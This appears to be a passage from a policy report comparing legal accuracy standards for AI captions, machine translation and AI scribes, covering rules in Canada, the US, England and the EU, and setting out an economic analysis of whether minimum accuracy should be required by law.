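In most of the cases so far, a vendor or buyer chose the acceptance threshold, often without measuring anything. Some laws and regulations set a minimum standard instead. They can specify a number, such as a score for captions, or a procedure, such as review by a translator. They can also require two language versions to be equal, or require a system to be accurate enough and leave someone else to decide what that means.

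| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, live English captions | A score of at least 98 on the NER model | Certified evaluators | In force since 2019 |
| US, television captions | Accurate, synchronised, complete and well-placed captions | Mostly viewers, by complaining | In effect since 2015 |
| US, Section 1557 (health) | Human review of machine-translated critical text | The health provider | In force |
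| England, AI note-takers | Clinician's review of every note | The clinician | Guidance, revised in July 2026 |
| Canada, Official Languages Act | Equality of English and French | A commissioner and the courts | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level of accuracy" | Mostly the developer | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### A number: live captions

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, requires live English captions to score at least 98 on the NER model, which deducts most for misleading errors. The CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* also lists targets of 100% for pre-recorded programmes and 85% for live French captions. The French target is not an NER score, so it isn't directly comparable with the English one.

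The CRTC took seven years to arrive at a workable accuracy standard for captions. Its first rule, from 2012, required 95% on a word-for-word test, which only 19% of programmes passed. The Canadian Association of the Deaf's *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024) describes that method as "ineffective and unworkable". In December 2015, broadcasters and an alliance of caption users met and agreed to evaluate the NER model. The CRTC (2016) suspended the 95% requirement during a trial, then set the new standard in *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019). People who depend on captions therefore helped to choose the measure, which readers of machine-translated leaflets rarely get to do.

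Under the wording that the CRTC (2019) proposed for consultation, certified evaluators score captions by comparing them with the soundtrack, so they can catch errors that a deaf viewer cannot notice. The CRTC (2025) reports that it now requires broadcasters to submit their accuracy results. It can attach conditions to a broadcaster's licence, and since a 2023 change to the Broadcasting Act it can also fine a company up to C$10 million for a first violation.

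It is hard to tell how much the rule has improved captions. Human captioners in the North American samples described earlier comfortably exceeded the minimum, but British live captions also averaged above 98% without a binding minimum.

Automatic captions are close to the minimum accuracy. If mistakes about who was speaking are counted, the captioning software Lexi would pass on its average but fail on the school science lesson. A broadcaster's ability to use it would therefore depend on whether the regulator applied the minimum to an average or to each programme. But a numerical rule applies equally to people and software, so a broadcaster can switch to software once it is accurate enough.

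Automatic captions will probably become more common. Hathout reports in *CRTC mandates closed captioning targets on streamers* that in May 2026 the CRTC ordered streaming services to caption new original programmes within one year and their entire catalogues within five. Companies with large back catalogues have an obvious reason to choose the cheapest method.

Ofcom, the British regulator, has been more cautious about setting accuracy minimums. Its binding rules are mainly quotas for how much programming a channel must subtitle. Between 2013 and 2015 it made broadcasters score samples of their live subtitles with the NER model and had outside researchers check the results. Publishing scores puts some pressure on broadcasters, but Ofcom did not make 98% a legal minimum.

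The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went further than Ofcom in one respect by making caption accuracy a legal requirement. Captions must match the spoken words, in order and correctly spelled. But when the FCC adopted the rule in 2014, it declined to set a minimum accuracy percentage. It overlooks trivial errors, and for live programmes it considers how hard the captioning was and whether the errors kept viewers from following the programme. Channels with revenue under $3 million a year do not have to caption.

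Enforcement of caption rules in the United States usually starts with a viewer's complaint. That works for garbled captions, which a deaf viewer can see, but not for errors that read normally. If a newsreader tells residents to leave by the north road and the caption reads "south road", the viewers who need the caption are the least likely to know it is wrong.

Under the Canadian rule, captions can lose points for that error and still pass. Captions with 20 serious errors in 1,000 words, and no other errors, would score exactly 98 and pass. A regulator worried about critical errors would need a second limit, such as a maximum number of serious errors per hour.

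### A procedure: human review of health translations

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations require language help to be free, "accurate and timely", without saying how accurate. For machine translation, they require a check. Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the regulation, a qualified human translator must review the translation if any of these conditions applies:

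- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A pharmacy that takes federal health money would have to get its Spanish medicine leaflet reviewed, because a dosage instruction meets at least the first two conditions. A translator who compared the leaflet with the English version would very probably notice the missing "not".

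The reviewer must be qualified. *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, summarises a letter in which the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned providers not to rely on employees who merely describe themselves as proficient. By the firm's account, the office wants the review "as soon as practicable", which suggests that a patient could sometimes go home with an unchecked translation. The regulation gives no deadline.

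The rule also doesn't require translators to catch a minimum share of errors, so a hospital whose translator catches 30% of critical errors complies just as fully as one whose translator catches 80%. The hospital first decides which texts need review, although HHS can disagree later.

The rules for spoken interpretation are less clear. According to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, providers must offer a qualified interpreter, and the definition includes proficiency in both languages and respect for interpreters' ethics, but the framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI. A hospital would be taking a legal risk if it replaced its interpreters with an app, but might not be if it offered the app alongside an interpreter.

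Patients can complain to HHS, which usually seeks a voluntary settlement. The harshest penalty HHS can impose is cutting off federal funding. This would ruin many hospitals and hurt their patients, so the threat is serious but hard to carry out.

The rule's practical effect is uncertain, partly because many patients get no translation to review. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. A hospital that hands out instructions only in English avoids the cost of a review. It may be violating its broader duty to take reasonable steps to give patients meaningful access, but that violation is harder to prove than a missing review.

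The case for checking AI translations is strong in some languages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compared AI with professional translations in four languages. The AI translations were worse on every measure in Simplified Chinese, Somali and Vietnamese, and often contained errors that could affect a patient's care. In Spanish, they were about as good as the professional ones in adequacy and error severity, but still worse at preserving meaning. Section 1557 requires the same review in all four languages, whereas a numerical threshold might eventually let hospitals skip it for Spanish.

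### Is the Section 1557 rule still in force?

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations. HHS (2026) confirmed on 1 June that the ruling covers only provisions on gender identity. HHS also said it will keep enforcing protections based on national origin, the category under which US law protects people with limited English.

The second change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law that also applies to health providers with federal funding. In December 2025, the HHS rules under both laws still banned unintentional as well as intentional discrimination, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group. On 23 July 2026, HHS removed unintentional discrimination from its Title VI rules. LeadingAge, an association of services for older people, says in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026)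 that the changes are limited to Title VI.

The translation rule therefore remains in force, and its wording now matters more. A hospital that hands out an unchecked translation rarely means to discriminate, so intent would be very hard to prove. Under the Section 1557 regulation, an investigator should only need to show that no qualified translator reviewed the text. But Section 1557 uses the enforcement methods of Title VI and other civil rights laws, so a hospital may well argue that intent matters under Section 1557 too.

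### AI note-takers in England

NHS England, which runs England's health service, also relies on human review. In its guidance on AI scribes, it tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. The guidance is not law, but for a while it also referred to a legal requirement.

NHS England published the first version of its guidance on ambient voice technology in April 2025. It considered products that only transcribe to be "likely not medical devices", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Products that used generative AI to summarise a consultation probably were medical devices, and their makers would have to register them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

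Few vendors seem to have acted on this. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 AI scribes available to British clinicians in November 2025, and the vendors of only nine explicitly claimed that their product was a Class I device, the lowest-risk class.

Registration in Class I also gave limited assurance, because manufacturers in that class declare their own compliance. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body, so a scribe registered in Class I might never have had its accuracy independently tested.

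NHS England's national list of suppliers has the same weakness. Suppliers "self-declare compliance", according to NHS England's tender notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025). They must provide a document on their model's accuracy, evidence of benefit in the NHS, and a video of up to three minutes for each feature. Staff check that the application is complete and give feedback on the videos. The notice sets no minimum accuracy. Suppliers can rerecord a video until the scribe makes no mistakes, so the videos are weaker evidence than Ontario's two test consultations, which used the same recordings for every vendor. The list had 23 suppliers by late April 2026, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026).

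On 29 July 2026, the MHRA relaxed the position on which AI scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Nor is one that drafts letters or suggests clinical codes from terms used in the conversation. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and so is one that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself.

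Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on its maker's stated purpose, so one of two identical products can be a device while the other is not. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that only summarises but counts as a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Accuracy plays no direct part, so a scribe that often records the wrong drug could stay outside the device rules, while a nearly perfect one would come under them if its maker made that kind of claim.

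The MHRA's approach fits the legal definition of a medical device, and it spares makers of simple tools some paperwork. But makers of ordinary scribes no longer have a duty under device law to monitor their products after sale. NHS clinical safety standards still require suppliers and buyers to document the risks.

The remaining responsibility falls mainly on hospitals and clinicians. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, says users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" what a scribe produces. It also asks boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance, including when a vendor updates its model, which would help with products that change after approval.

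NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, tells buyers to define their own measures of accuracy and to audit notes independently of the manufacturer, but it gives no numerical target. Its section on regulation is inconsistent. NHS England updated the section to match the MHRA's position, but a box there still describes products that summarise with generative AI as likely to be medical devices.

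Ignoring the guidance carries no penalty in itself, but a hospital might have to compensate a patient harmed by a wrong note, and inspectors may ask whether staff were properly trained. NHS England describes liability for AI as "complex and largely uncharted".

### Equality between English and French

Canada's Official Languages Act protects readers by making the English and French versions of federal laws, regulations and many official notices equally authoritative under section 13. It does not set a minimum accuracy score or require a check.

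Suppose such a notice gives a deadline of 13 May in English and 30 May in French. On a Washington DC website with the disclaimer described earlier, the English date would apply. In Canada neither date applies automatically, so a court would have to decide which one the law supports. A French speaker who applied on 20 May would at least have a case, so the government has good reason to compare the two versions before publishing them.

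For everyday services, such as a web page about pensions, the Act gives people a right to deal with many federal offices in either language. The Supreme Court held in *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009) that the services must be of equal quality.

A complaint doesn't require an error score. Anyone who reads both English and French can compare the two pages and write to the Commissioner of Official Languages, who investigates. Many people could do this, since about 18% of Canadians said in the 2021 census that they could hold a conversation in both languages. But someone who reads only French, and depends most on the translation, is still unlikely to notice a hidden error.

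If the commissioner's investigation does not settle the matter, the complainant can go to the Federal Court, which can award damages. In 2019 it awarded Michel Thibodeau $1,500 because drinking fountains in Senate buildings had buttons marked only "push". Missing French is easy to prove, but deciding whether a French page is worse than the English one takes more judgement, especially when the French is fluent. Parliament strengthened the Act in 2023 by letting the commissioner issue orders and by allowing fines, though only against certain transport organisations that serve travellers.

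The Act covers English and French and mainly binds federal institutions. A person who reads a federal page in Punjabi has no equivalent right, and the Act doesn't apply to Ontario's AI scribes. Equal versions can also both be wrong, as when the French page repeats an incorrect deadline from the English page.

### A general duty: Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to maintain it throughout their use. Accuracy here means how well a system performs its intended task, so a suitable measure could be, for example, the share of melanomas that an app finds.

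The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure. The developer chooses the accuracy measures, explains in its technical documents why they suit the system, and reports the expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people. It must also state the accuracy level in its instructions to buyers. In most cases the developer then assesses its own compliance, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, though some products need an outside assessment. National authorities can later fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

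European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. It is meant to cover how to choose, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. Developers will not have to use the standard, but once the EU has formally adopted it, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it has met the corresponding legal requirements.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to focus on procedure, because standards bodies tend to avoid value judgements and no single error rate would suit every use. For example, an AI system that grades school exams, which the Act treats as high-risk, might give the right grade 85% of the time. Its developer would learn from the standard how to measure and document that accuracy, but probably not whether it is high enough.

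The duty still has some force because the Act ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and the general state of the art. If competing systems gave the right grade 95% of the time, an authority could argue that 85% was no longer appropriate. But it would have to win that argument case by case, against a developer who knows the system much better. The European Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

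The duty does not apply yet, so there is no evidence of its effect. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as grading exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review.

### Systems outside the high-risk category

Article 15 would not cover most of the systems described so far, even if they all operated in the EU. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, or if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. Translation, captioning and summarising are not themselves on the list.

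| System | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Melanoma app that needs outside certification | Yes |
| System that assesses who qualifies for a public benefit | Generally yes |
| Chatbot that only explains the benefit rules | Generally no |
| AI scribe that only drafts notes | Generally no |
| Machine translation of a health website or leaflet | Generally no |
| Live captions | Generally no |
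| News summaries | Generally no |

The Catalan health service is in the EU, but the AI Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems would not have covered its translated vaccination pages. Alaska's probate chatbot would be a closer case if it were used in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but the chatbot helps members of the public, so it would probably not be on the list.

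Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the translation of initial documents as a preparatory task that can keep a system out of the high-risk category, even in a sensitive field such as asylum. The reasoning is that preparatory work has little effect on the final decision. That is often true, but if an asylum seeker writes "I was not in the army" and the translation drops the "not", the official may decide the case on the wrong facts.

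### Which rules can be enforced

A minimum standard is easiest to enforce when a regulator can prove a breach without first arguing about what "accurate" means. Canada's caption rule makes this possible because an evaluator can score a programme, and a score of 97 is a failure. This kind of rule requires an agreed measure and paid evaluators to apply it.

HHS can also enforce the review rule in Section 1557. An investigator can ask a hospital who reviewed a discharge sheet and what qualifications that person had, but the answers show only that a review took place. In practice, the translator sets the threshold when she decides what to correct, and HHS would have to check a sample of her work to learn how good it was. NHS England's guidance similarly leaves the threshold to buyers and clinicians, but without a comparable sanction. If a buyer never defines a measure of accuracy, the vendor's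 own standard applies by default.

The Official Languages Act is enforced through individual complaints. That works for a single error, such as a notice that gives two different deadlines, but it would be a slow way to find out whether a tool that has translated 380 million words is reliable. The FCC's caption rule has a similar limit because it also depends on someone noticing the error.

Under Article 15, the vendor sets the initial threshold, which will stand unless an authority or a court rejects it. The vendor will still have to give its buyers a figure and be ready to defend it, whereas more than half of the AI FactSheets described earlier contained no performance results.

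## Should minimum accuracy be required by law?

A legal minimum for accuracy is worth having only if buyers and vendors would otherwise settle for too little. Economists have a well-known explanation of how this can happen, based on the market for used cars.

### Why the market may settle too low

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes a market in which only the sellers know how good each car is, so all cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less.

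In Akerlof's numerical example, this ends with no sales at all. In dollar terms, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, evenly spread, and buyers value each car at one and a half times its owner's value. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their car at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

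Suppose two vendors translate leaflets into Spanish for pharmacies, and only one pays a translator $40 to check each leaflet. Both versions read well, so a pharmacist who knows no Spanish has no reason to pay more for the checked one. The careful vendor earns $40 less per leaflet and may well stop checking.

The pharmacist may never find out about the missing "not", whereas someone who buys a bad car finds out when it breaks down. Economists call a product whose quality the customer has to take on trust a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the category to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, and surveys work on experts, such as mechanics, who know better than the customer what the customer needs. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, mentions a second definition that fits the leaflet better,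 in which customers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food.

A translation vendor can cheat customers in the same ways as a dishonest mechanic. It can sell raw machine translation to a customer who needs a checked text, sell full post-editing for an email that nobody will keep, or charge for post-editing it didn't do. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep experts honest, but only if customers can verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for doing too little. A driver can verify a repair by asking for the old part. A pharmacy could ask for the post-editor's tracked changes, which would show that somebody edited the leaflet but not that she caught every error.

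In some markets, reputation gives sellers a reason to maintain quality. Carl Shapiro modelled a market in which buyers learn about quality only after they buy. Sellers of good products can charge more than their costs, which rewards them for protecting their reputation. This depends on buyers eventually noticing bad quality, and hidden errors can prevent that. Still, translation between major languages has become much more accurate without any law requiring it, partly because developers compete on public tests. The market is more likely to fail where nobody publishes a test, as with translations of medicine leaflets into Somali.

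### When someone else bears the harm

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Quality Assurance in Translation* (2014), an older industry standard, points out that the person who orders a translation is often not its reader and may not know the language. Buying a translation therefore differs from buying a used car, which the buyer usually drives.

This changes the rule for deciding when a check is worth its cost. A buyer who bears only a share *s* of the harm will pay for a check only when

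*s* × *d* × *p* × *H* > *r*

In the earlier example, a $40 check prevented $80 of harm but saved the organisation only $8, because it bore only a tenth of the harm. A pharmacy in that position would have to bear more than half of the harm for the check to save it more than it cost.

If a deployer bears only a tenth of the harm from errors, the highest critical-error rate it will accept in unchecked leaflets rises from 1% to 10%.

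Better information would not solve this problem, because even a pharmacist who knew the exact error rate would save money by skipping the check. But when a company translates a contract for its own use, it bears most of the loss from a mistake, so there is little reason to require a minimum accuracy by law in such cases.

### What a minimum standard does to a market

Leland (1979) used a model like Akerlof's to work out when a minimum standard, such as a licence to practise medicine, makes society better off. The blog Healthcare Economist explains the mathematics. In the model, doctors range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and better doctors can earn more elsewhere. Suppose that at the going fee only doctors below 0.6 stay in practice, so the average quality is 0.3. If a licence excludes everyone below 0.2, the average rises to 0.4. Patients will pay more because care is better and scarcer,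 and the higher fee attracts some doctors from above 0.6. But the licence has excluded a third of the original doctors, and some of their patients may now have no doctor.

A low minimum can therefore help, while a high one does more harm than good. According to the blog, a standard is most useful when customers care a lot about quality, would keep buying at a higher price, and quality is cheap to provide. A Spanish medicine leaflet in the United States meets all three conditions, since a wrong dose matters a great deal, patients need the information, and Spanish translators are easy to find. The case for a standard is much weaker for a Somali version of a museum's opening hours.

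Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees with Leland that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. He also shows that some of Leland's results do not hold if better sellers have lower costs. This could be true of AI, since the company with the most accurate translation system may also run it most cheaply. Worse vendors would then find it hard to drive that company out of the market.

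A standard can also affect competition. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled firms that pay a fixed cost to develop a better product and then compete on price. A minimum forces the firms with the worst products to improve. The firms with the best products improve too, to stand out, but the gap in quality still narrows, so firms compete harder on price. Customers get better products for their money, and more people buy. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, reached the opposite result for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. In his model, even a mild standard makes society worse off.

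Ronnen's model is probably closer to AI translation, because vendors have high development costs and can serve new customers quickly at a posted price. Valletti's may be closer to human post-editing, where the number of translators limits how much a company can sell. But in Ronnen's model, the best firms improve because customers can see the difference and will pay for it. If customers can't judge accuracy, a vendor has little reason to exceed the minimum, so a law would work better if it also required vendors to publish their accuracy results.

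### What translators, deaf organisations, agencies and vendors want

Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. A high standard keeps out competitors, and translators may have this incentive when they ask for rules on AI.

The American Translators Association's *ATA Statement on Artificial Intelligence* accepts AI for predictable, low-risk content and for drafts that an expert will revise, but calls for trained professionals to handle health, legal, financial and public-sector text. In its *Position and Discussion Papers*, the International Federation of Translators firmly opposes replacing interpreters with machine output that nobody supervises or revises. The board of the National Court Reporters Association took a similar view of captions and court records in February, deciding that speech recognition can help but can't match a trained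 person (NCRA, 2026). Brehm (2026), who handles the association's relations with state governments, supports a bill that would require accurate captions made by humans for official federal communications.

These groups are right that AI output can look accurate to people who can't check it, as the museum experiment showed. But requiring a human to do the work doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Under the captioning bill, a federal agency could not rely on automatic captions even if they had fewer serious errors than captions written by a person. The American Translators Association's statement gives no error rate at which it would accept an unchecked AI translation of a medical text.

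Some organisations with fewer jobs at stake also oppose high-risk uses of AI. The American Translators Association's *Think AI Should Replace Interpreters*, written against a Wisconsin proposal to let courts replace interpreters with AI, quotes the National Center for State Courts as opposing AI for live interpreting in court. The centre funded Alaska's probate chatbot, so it does not oppose all uses of AI.

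Deaf organisations represent people who would use AI-generated signing. The British Deaf Association (2025) is neither for nor against AI that produces British Sign Language. It thinks AI could greatly increase the number of translated websites, and says AI signing already seems to work well for narrow uses such as train station displays. It also warns that government departments, the largest buyers of sign language services, may choose products that seem cheap but cause expensive problems later. It wants a deaf-led framework for quality and safety. *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025), a report for the European Union of the Deaf, goes further and calls for a right to professional human interpreters. WFD and WASLI (2018), the world bodies for deaf people and for sign language interpreters, had already cautioned against replacing human signers with animated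 avatars.

Public agencies tend to recommend AI as an aid to translation. The US government's *Introduction to translation technology* suggests using the European Commission's translation tool to get the gist of a text or as a starting point for a better translation. The director of the EU's Translation Centre describes AI as a tool and not a complete solution.

Language companies often prefer to let the customer choose a level of quality. In CETRA's *ASTM F2575 Translation QA Guide Updates*, Jiri Stejskal, the translation company's chief executive, welcomes a framework in which buyers and providers agree on the level, because it greatly affects the price. MasterWord's *Translation Grades are Coming* reports that Arle Lommel, one of the researchers behind the MQM calculation, believes fixed grades of translation protect both sides. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Language Translation*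 (2025), which Stejskal's committee maintains, the customer selects a grade, but the standard sets no quality measures. These arrangements suit the buyer and the provider, but the patient who reads a translated leaflet is not a party to their contract.

### Would a minimum leave people with nothing to read?

Reviewed translations cost far more than raw ones, so a strict law could mean far fewer translations. Suppose that an agency's budget buys either 100 reviewed pages or 10,000 raw ones. Each correct page is worth *b* to its readers, and each page with a critical error does them harm *h*. If reviewed pages have no errors, they are worth 100*b* in total, and the raw pages are worth

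10,000 × [(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*]

The raw pages are therefore the better choice as long as

*p* < 0.99*b* / (*b* + *h*)

If a critical error does 9 times as much harm as a correct page does good, raw translation is the better choice as long as fewer than 9.9% of pages have a critical error. If it does 99 times as much harm, the limit is 0.99%.

The large difference in the number of pages hardly matters. If the budget bought only 1,000 raw pages instead of 10,000, the first limit would fall from 9.9% to 9%. It matters much more whether a raw page does more good than harm on average, because if it doesn't, publishing 10,000 of them only increases the harm. It also makes little difference if reviewers miss a fifth of the errors.

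Other assumptions matter more. The benefit *b* depends on what readers would do without the page. A patient who would otherwise have asked the pharmacist gains little from a raw leaflet, so the highest error rate she should accept is close to zero. The calculation also adds up benefits and harms to different people, and some people would object to putting a few patients in hospital so that thousands can read about parking permits. Finally, it treats the budget as fixed, although a law could make an agency spend more, and should do so where a $40 check prevents $80 of harm.

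The most unrealistic assumption is that all pages are equally important. Suppose instead that 50 of the 10,000 pages are medicine leaflets, each worth 100*b* if correct and doing 9,900*b* of harm if critically wrong. The rest are ordinary pages with *h* = 9*b*, and 2% of raw pages of each kind have a critical error. On average, a raw ordinary page is then worth 0.8*b*, while a raw leaflet does 100*b* of harm.

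| What the agency does | Total value |
|---|---|
| Publishes all 10,000 pages raw | 2,960*b* |
| Reviews the leaflets and 50 other pages, publishes nothing else | 5,050*b* |
| Publishes the 9,950 ordinary pages raw, leaves out the leaflets | 7,960*b* |
| Reviews the leaflets, publishes 5,000 ordinary pages raw | 9,000*b* |

A law requiring the agency to review everything would produce the second result, and having no law might produce the first. A tiered standard that requires review for the leaflets but not for ordinary pages gives the best result. The numbers are invented, and if the leaflets were less important, the agency might do better to leave them out. But the example shows why the access argument supports a narrow legal minimum rather than none at all.

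Under a tiered standard, somebody has to sort the pages. If the agency sorts them, it has a reason to classify too many as ordinary, so the law should name the obvious exceptions, such as doses, deadlines and evacuation orders.

### Gaming, outdated numbers and human error

Vendors could learn to pass a test without becoming more accurate, for example by training a system on the test texts. A regulator can make this harder by drawing fresh samples from what the system actually publishes. But Venade is worried about gaming under rules that have no accuracy requirement. He argues that institutions that must be accessible to deaf people are turning to AI as the cheapest way to comply. If a law requires only that a website offer sign language, a company can comply by installing an avatar that deaf visitors can't follow.

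Fixed numbers can also go out of date, but they stay useful longer than rules about method. The automatic systems that Romero-Fresco and Fresno tested in 2020 would have failed Canada's 2019 minimum of 98 for live captions, while a newer one passes on average, with no change to the rule. A minimum can also become too easy to meet. If most systems score 99.5, a minimum of 98 benefits only the worst vendors, so the regulator should have to review it every few years.

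Human translators and interpreters make serious mistakes too, and sometimes there is no interpreter at all. *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025) cites a BBC investigation of births in England between 2018 and 2022, which found that interpreting problems contributed to at least 80 cases in which babies died or suffered serious brain injuries. A minimum-accuracy law that applied only to AI would not address this kind of harm.

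The fair approach is to hold AI systems and human translators to the same standard, but testing them the same way is impractical. A vendor can test a system on 300 documents once and show the result to every customer until the model changes. Testing each translator on 300 documents would cost more than many of them earn from a client in a year. Exams and qualifications are a cheaper but less direct way to assess people.

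### Small languages and unofficial use

A minimum accuracy that machine translation easily meets in Spanish may be impossible to meet in Dinka, and an agency could respond by dropping Dinka. Readers would lose useful translations if the system was only slightly below the minimum, though they would lose little if it invented much of its output. A law could let agencies publish translations that fall slightly short for less critical text, provided they give readers a number for a telephone interpreter.

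Banning bad translations without providing an alternative may also make their use harder to monitor. Wang reports a survey of 2,520 UK public service professionals, published in 2024, in which at least a third had used machine translation at work. Over half of those users did so on personal devices, and 72% of respondents said that machine translation had never come up in workplace training. If a hospital forbids unchecked translation and has no interpreter available, its nurses will probably translate on their phones, and nobody will record the errors.

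Wang's answer is to write guidelines, which he considers very scarce. His evidence of scarcity is two Google searches for one phrase, which missed documents such as Washington DC's 2023 guidance. But the survey suggests many staff have never seen any guidelines.

### Alternatives to a legal minimum

Vendors could publish their error rates. 3Play Media, a captioning company, did this for speech recognition in 2025 and reported error rates for sports three times as high as in the best-performing industries. A sports broadcaster can learn more from that than from an overall average. If translation vendors published figures for medicine leaflets, the careful vendor could show pharmacies what the extra $40 buys. Healthcare Economist notes that this kind of certification is probably better than licensing, since it leaves cheap products on sale for those who want them. But a pharmacy that bears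 a tenth of the harm could still buy the cheapest product after reading the figures.

Labels are aimed at readers instead. Venade wants sign language users to know when AI has generated what they are watching, which is fair. But a patient who learns that a machine translated her leaflet still can't tell which sentences, if any, are wrong. She would learn more from a label saying that a qualified translator had compared the leaflet with the English original. GALA, a language industry association, hosted a discussion of a proposal that could support such labels. The proposal has three grades, each with minimum levels of accuracy and fluency, whether a person or a machine did the work.

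Liability would make vendors or buyers pay for the harm they cause. At present, the American Translators Association warns, vendors disclaim all responsibility when a court or hospital relies on their AI. Akerlof's guarantees shift the risk to the seller, and a law could stop vendors from opting out. But victims of hidden errors seldom know they have been harmed. If one harmed patient in ten discovers the cause and gets full compensation, the pharmacy still pays for only a tenth of the harm and still skips the check. Courts would have to award five times the actual harm to make checking worthwhile.

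A compulsory review is easier to enforce because an inspector can see that it was skipped without finding anyone who was harmed. Skipping the review saves the pharmacy a net $32 per leaflet ($40 saved, less $8 in extra expected losses). If inspectors checked one leaflet in 100, a fine of more than $3,200 for each unreviewed leaflet would remove the incentive to skip reviews.

Independent testing is the best way to find out what a system can do before anyone relies on it. The American Translators Association reports that the World Health Organization tested Wordly, an AI interpreting product, for its own meetings, and only one of 90 tests got a passing grade. Newer systems may well do much better, which is a reason to repeat the test. A village clinic can't afford to run 90 tests as the WHO did, so public money for shared tests would help small buyers most. But buyers can ignore test results,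 as they can published error rates, unless a law or a funder requires a pass.

Giving people the right to a human on request costs less than providing one for everybody, because many people will be happy with the machine. Some may prefer it, and one participant in the British Deaf Association's discussions suggested that AI could offer new ways to protect confidentiality. The right is most useful in conversation, where people often notice that they have misunderstood each other. It is little help to someone reading a fluent leaflet, who has no reason to ask for a human. In court or before an operation, a human interpreter should therefore be the default, without the person having to ask.

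Readers could also test translations before publication. Venade wants deaf people from a range of backgrounds to test sign language systems rigorously, and slides from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, recommend human evaluation panels for signing avatars. Asking a panel whether a text is clear would measure only comprehensibility, and the pharmacy's leaflet would pass. But the pharmacist could ask 20 Spanish-speaking patients when they would take the medicine, and compare their answers with the English. If they all said "on an empty stomach", she would find the error, and she would need a colleague's Spanish only to translate the answers. Such a test checks only what the questions cover, so it would miss an omitted pregnancy warning unless she asked about pregnancy.
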